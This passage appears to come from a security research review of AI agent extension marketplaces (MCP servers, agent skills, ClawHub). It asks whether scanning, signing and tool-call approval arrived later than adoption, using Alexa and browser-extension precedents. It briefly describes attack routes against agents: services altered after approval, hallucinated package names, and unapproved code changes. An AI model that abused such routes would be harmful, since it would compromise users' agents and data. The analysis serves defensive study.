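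**Earlier marketplaces grew faster than their protection.** Koc and colleagues cite good evidence that protection in those marketplaces was weak. A study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills found poor vetting, misleading names, incompletely disclosed permissions, and services that developers changed after approval. Browser extensions that resembled already vetted ones stayed in stores after researchers found that they broke the rules. But these findings are undated, so they don't show that protection came late.

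ChatGPT plugins, which Koc and colleagues also cite, fit the premise badly. OpenAI's review of them may have been inadequate, as critics argued, but it did not come after mass adoption. Android, which Koc and colleagues don't cite, is also a poor match because its apps declare permissions that the operating system enforces. Bühler and colleagues had to borrow that idea for MCP servers, which had no equivalent.

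**Agent extensions resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter.** This premise is stronger. An Alexa developer could change a skill's service after Amazon had approved it, much as the operator of a remote MCP server can. Researchers also showed that predictable speech-recognition errors could send voice assistant users to an attacker's skill. Attackers can similarly exploit package names that models invent.

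Agent skills and voice skills also differ in what they can reach. Koc and colleagues note that agent skills add executable files and lasting changes to the agent's behaviour. A hostile voice skill could deceive its user, but it could not open the bookkeeper's saved passwords. The analogy is therefore more useful for predicting tricks with names and updates than how much harm they will do.

Growth again appears to have come before default protection inside hosts, much of which is still missing, but this order is unproven for scanners. For MCP, the first wave of repositories peaked in April 2025 and scanners existed by October at the latest, but the first scanner could be older than the wave. For skills, a research scanner appeared in the same month as the first large campaign, when the marketplaces already held tens of thousands of skills.

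It is not known whether abuse followed launch sooner for agent extensions than for earlier platforms. The first confirmed abuse came 296 days after launch for MCP and 103 days after launch for skills, but the same interval is not available for Alexa, Android or browser extensions. The interval was shorter for skills than for MCP, but attackers and researchers were already watching agents by the time skills launched.

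A faster cycle is plausible. Stein detected help from AI coding agents in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, so developers can probably fill a marketplace with less effort now. But the same agents can also help write scanners and fixes, and producing extensions faster doesn't by itself lengthen the delay before defences arrive.

The analogy is best used to generate hypotheses, such as the correct one that approval at listing will not be enough when the publisher can change the service later. It can't be used to estimate how late the defences are.

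### How far the lag can be narrowed down

*A Two-Dimensional Study*, Stein and Shan measure repositories, downloads and installation behaviour, but none calculates how far defences lag behind adoption. Combining sources gives rough limits on that lag for three controls.

ClawHub's scanning allows the tightest estimate of the lag between adoption and defence. The marketplace listed 2,857 skills in Koi's first audit, around the start of February 2026, and more than 10,700 by 16 February, so it crossed an adoption threshold of 10,000 in the first half of that month. Koc and colleagues, who collected their data on 31 May, describe a system that ran each skill through three detectors before publication. The lag was therefore at most about four months, but it could be much shorter, or even negative, because they don't report when the scanning started. The registry had still only proposed signing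 skills on 31 May, so the lag for signatures was still growing.

Approval of tool calls was present in 15 of the 21 surveyed production systems and in 37.2% of the open-source hosts on GitHub. If a defence counts as having arrived once half of all hosts have it, this one had arrived in the production systems but not yet in the open-source hosts.

None of the seven agent frameworks that Kan and colleagues tested in 2026 required new approval when an extension's code changed. Check Point had disclosed a closely related flaw in Cursor in summer 2025, so the developers of the other frameworks had public warning. The minimum lag for this control is therefore known, but its full length is not.

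All three estimates measure availability, because coverage cannot be determined from repository dates or package downloads. Host developers are best placed to measure coverage, for example by counting how many active installations run with the sandbox on.
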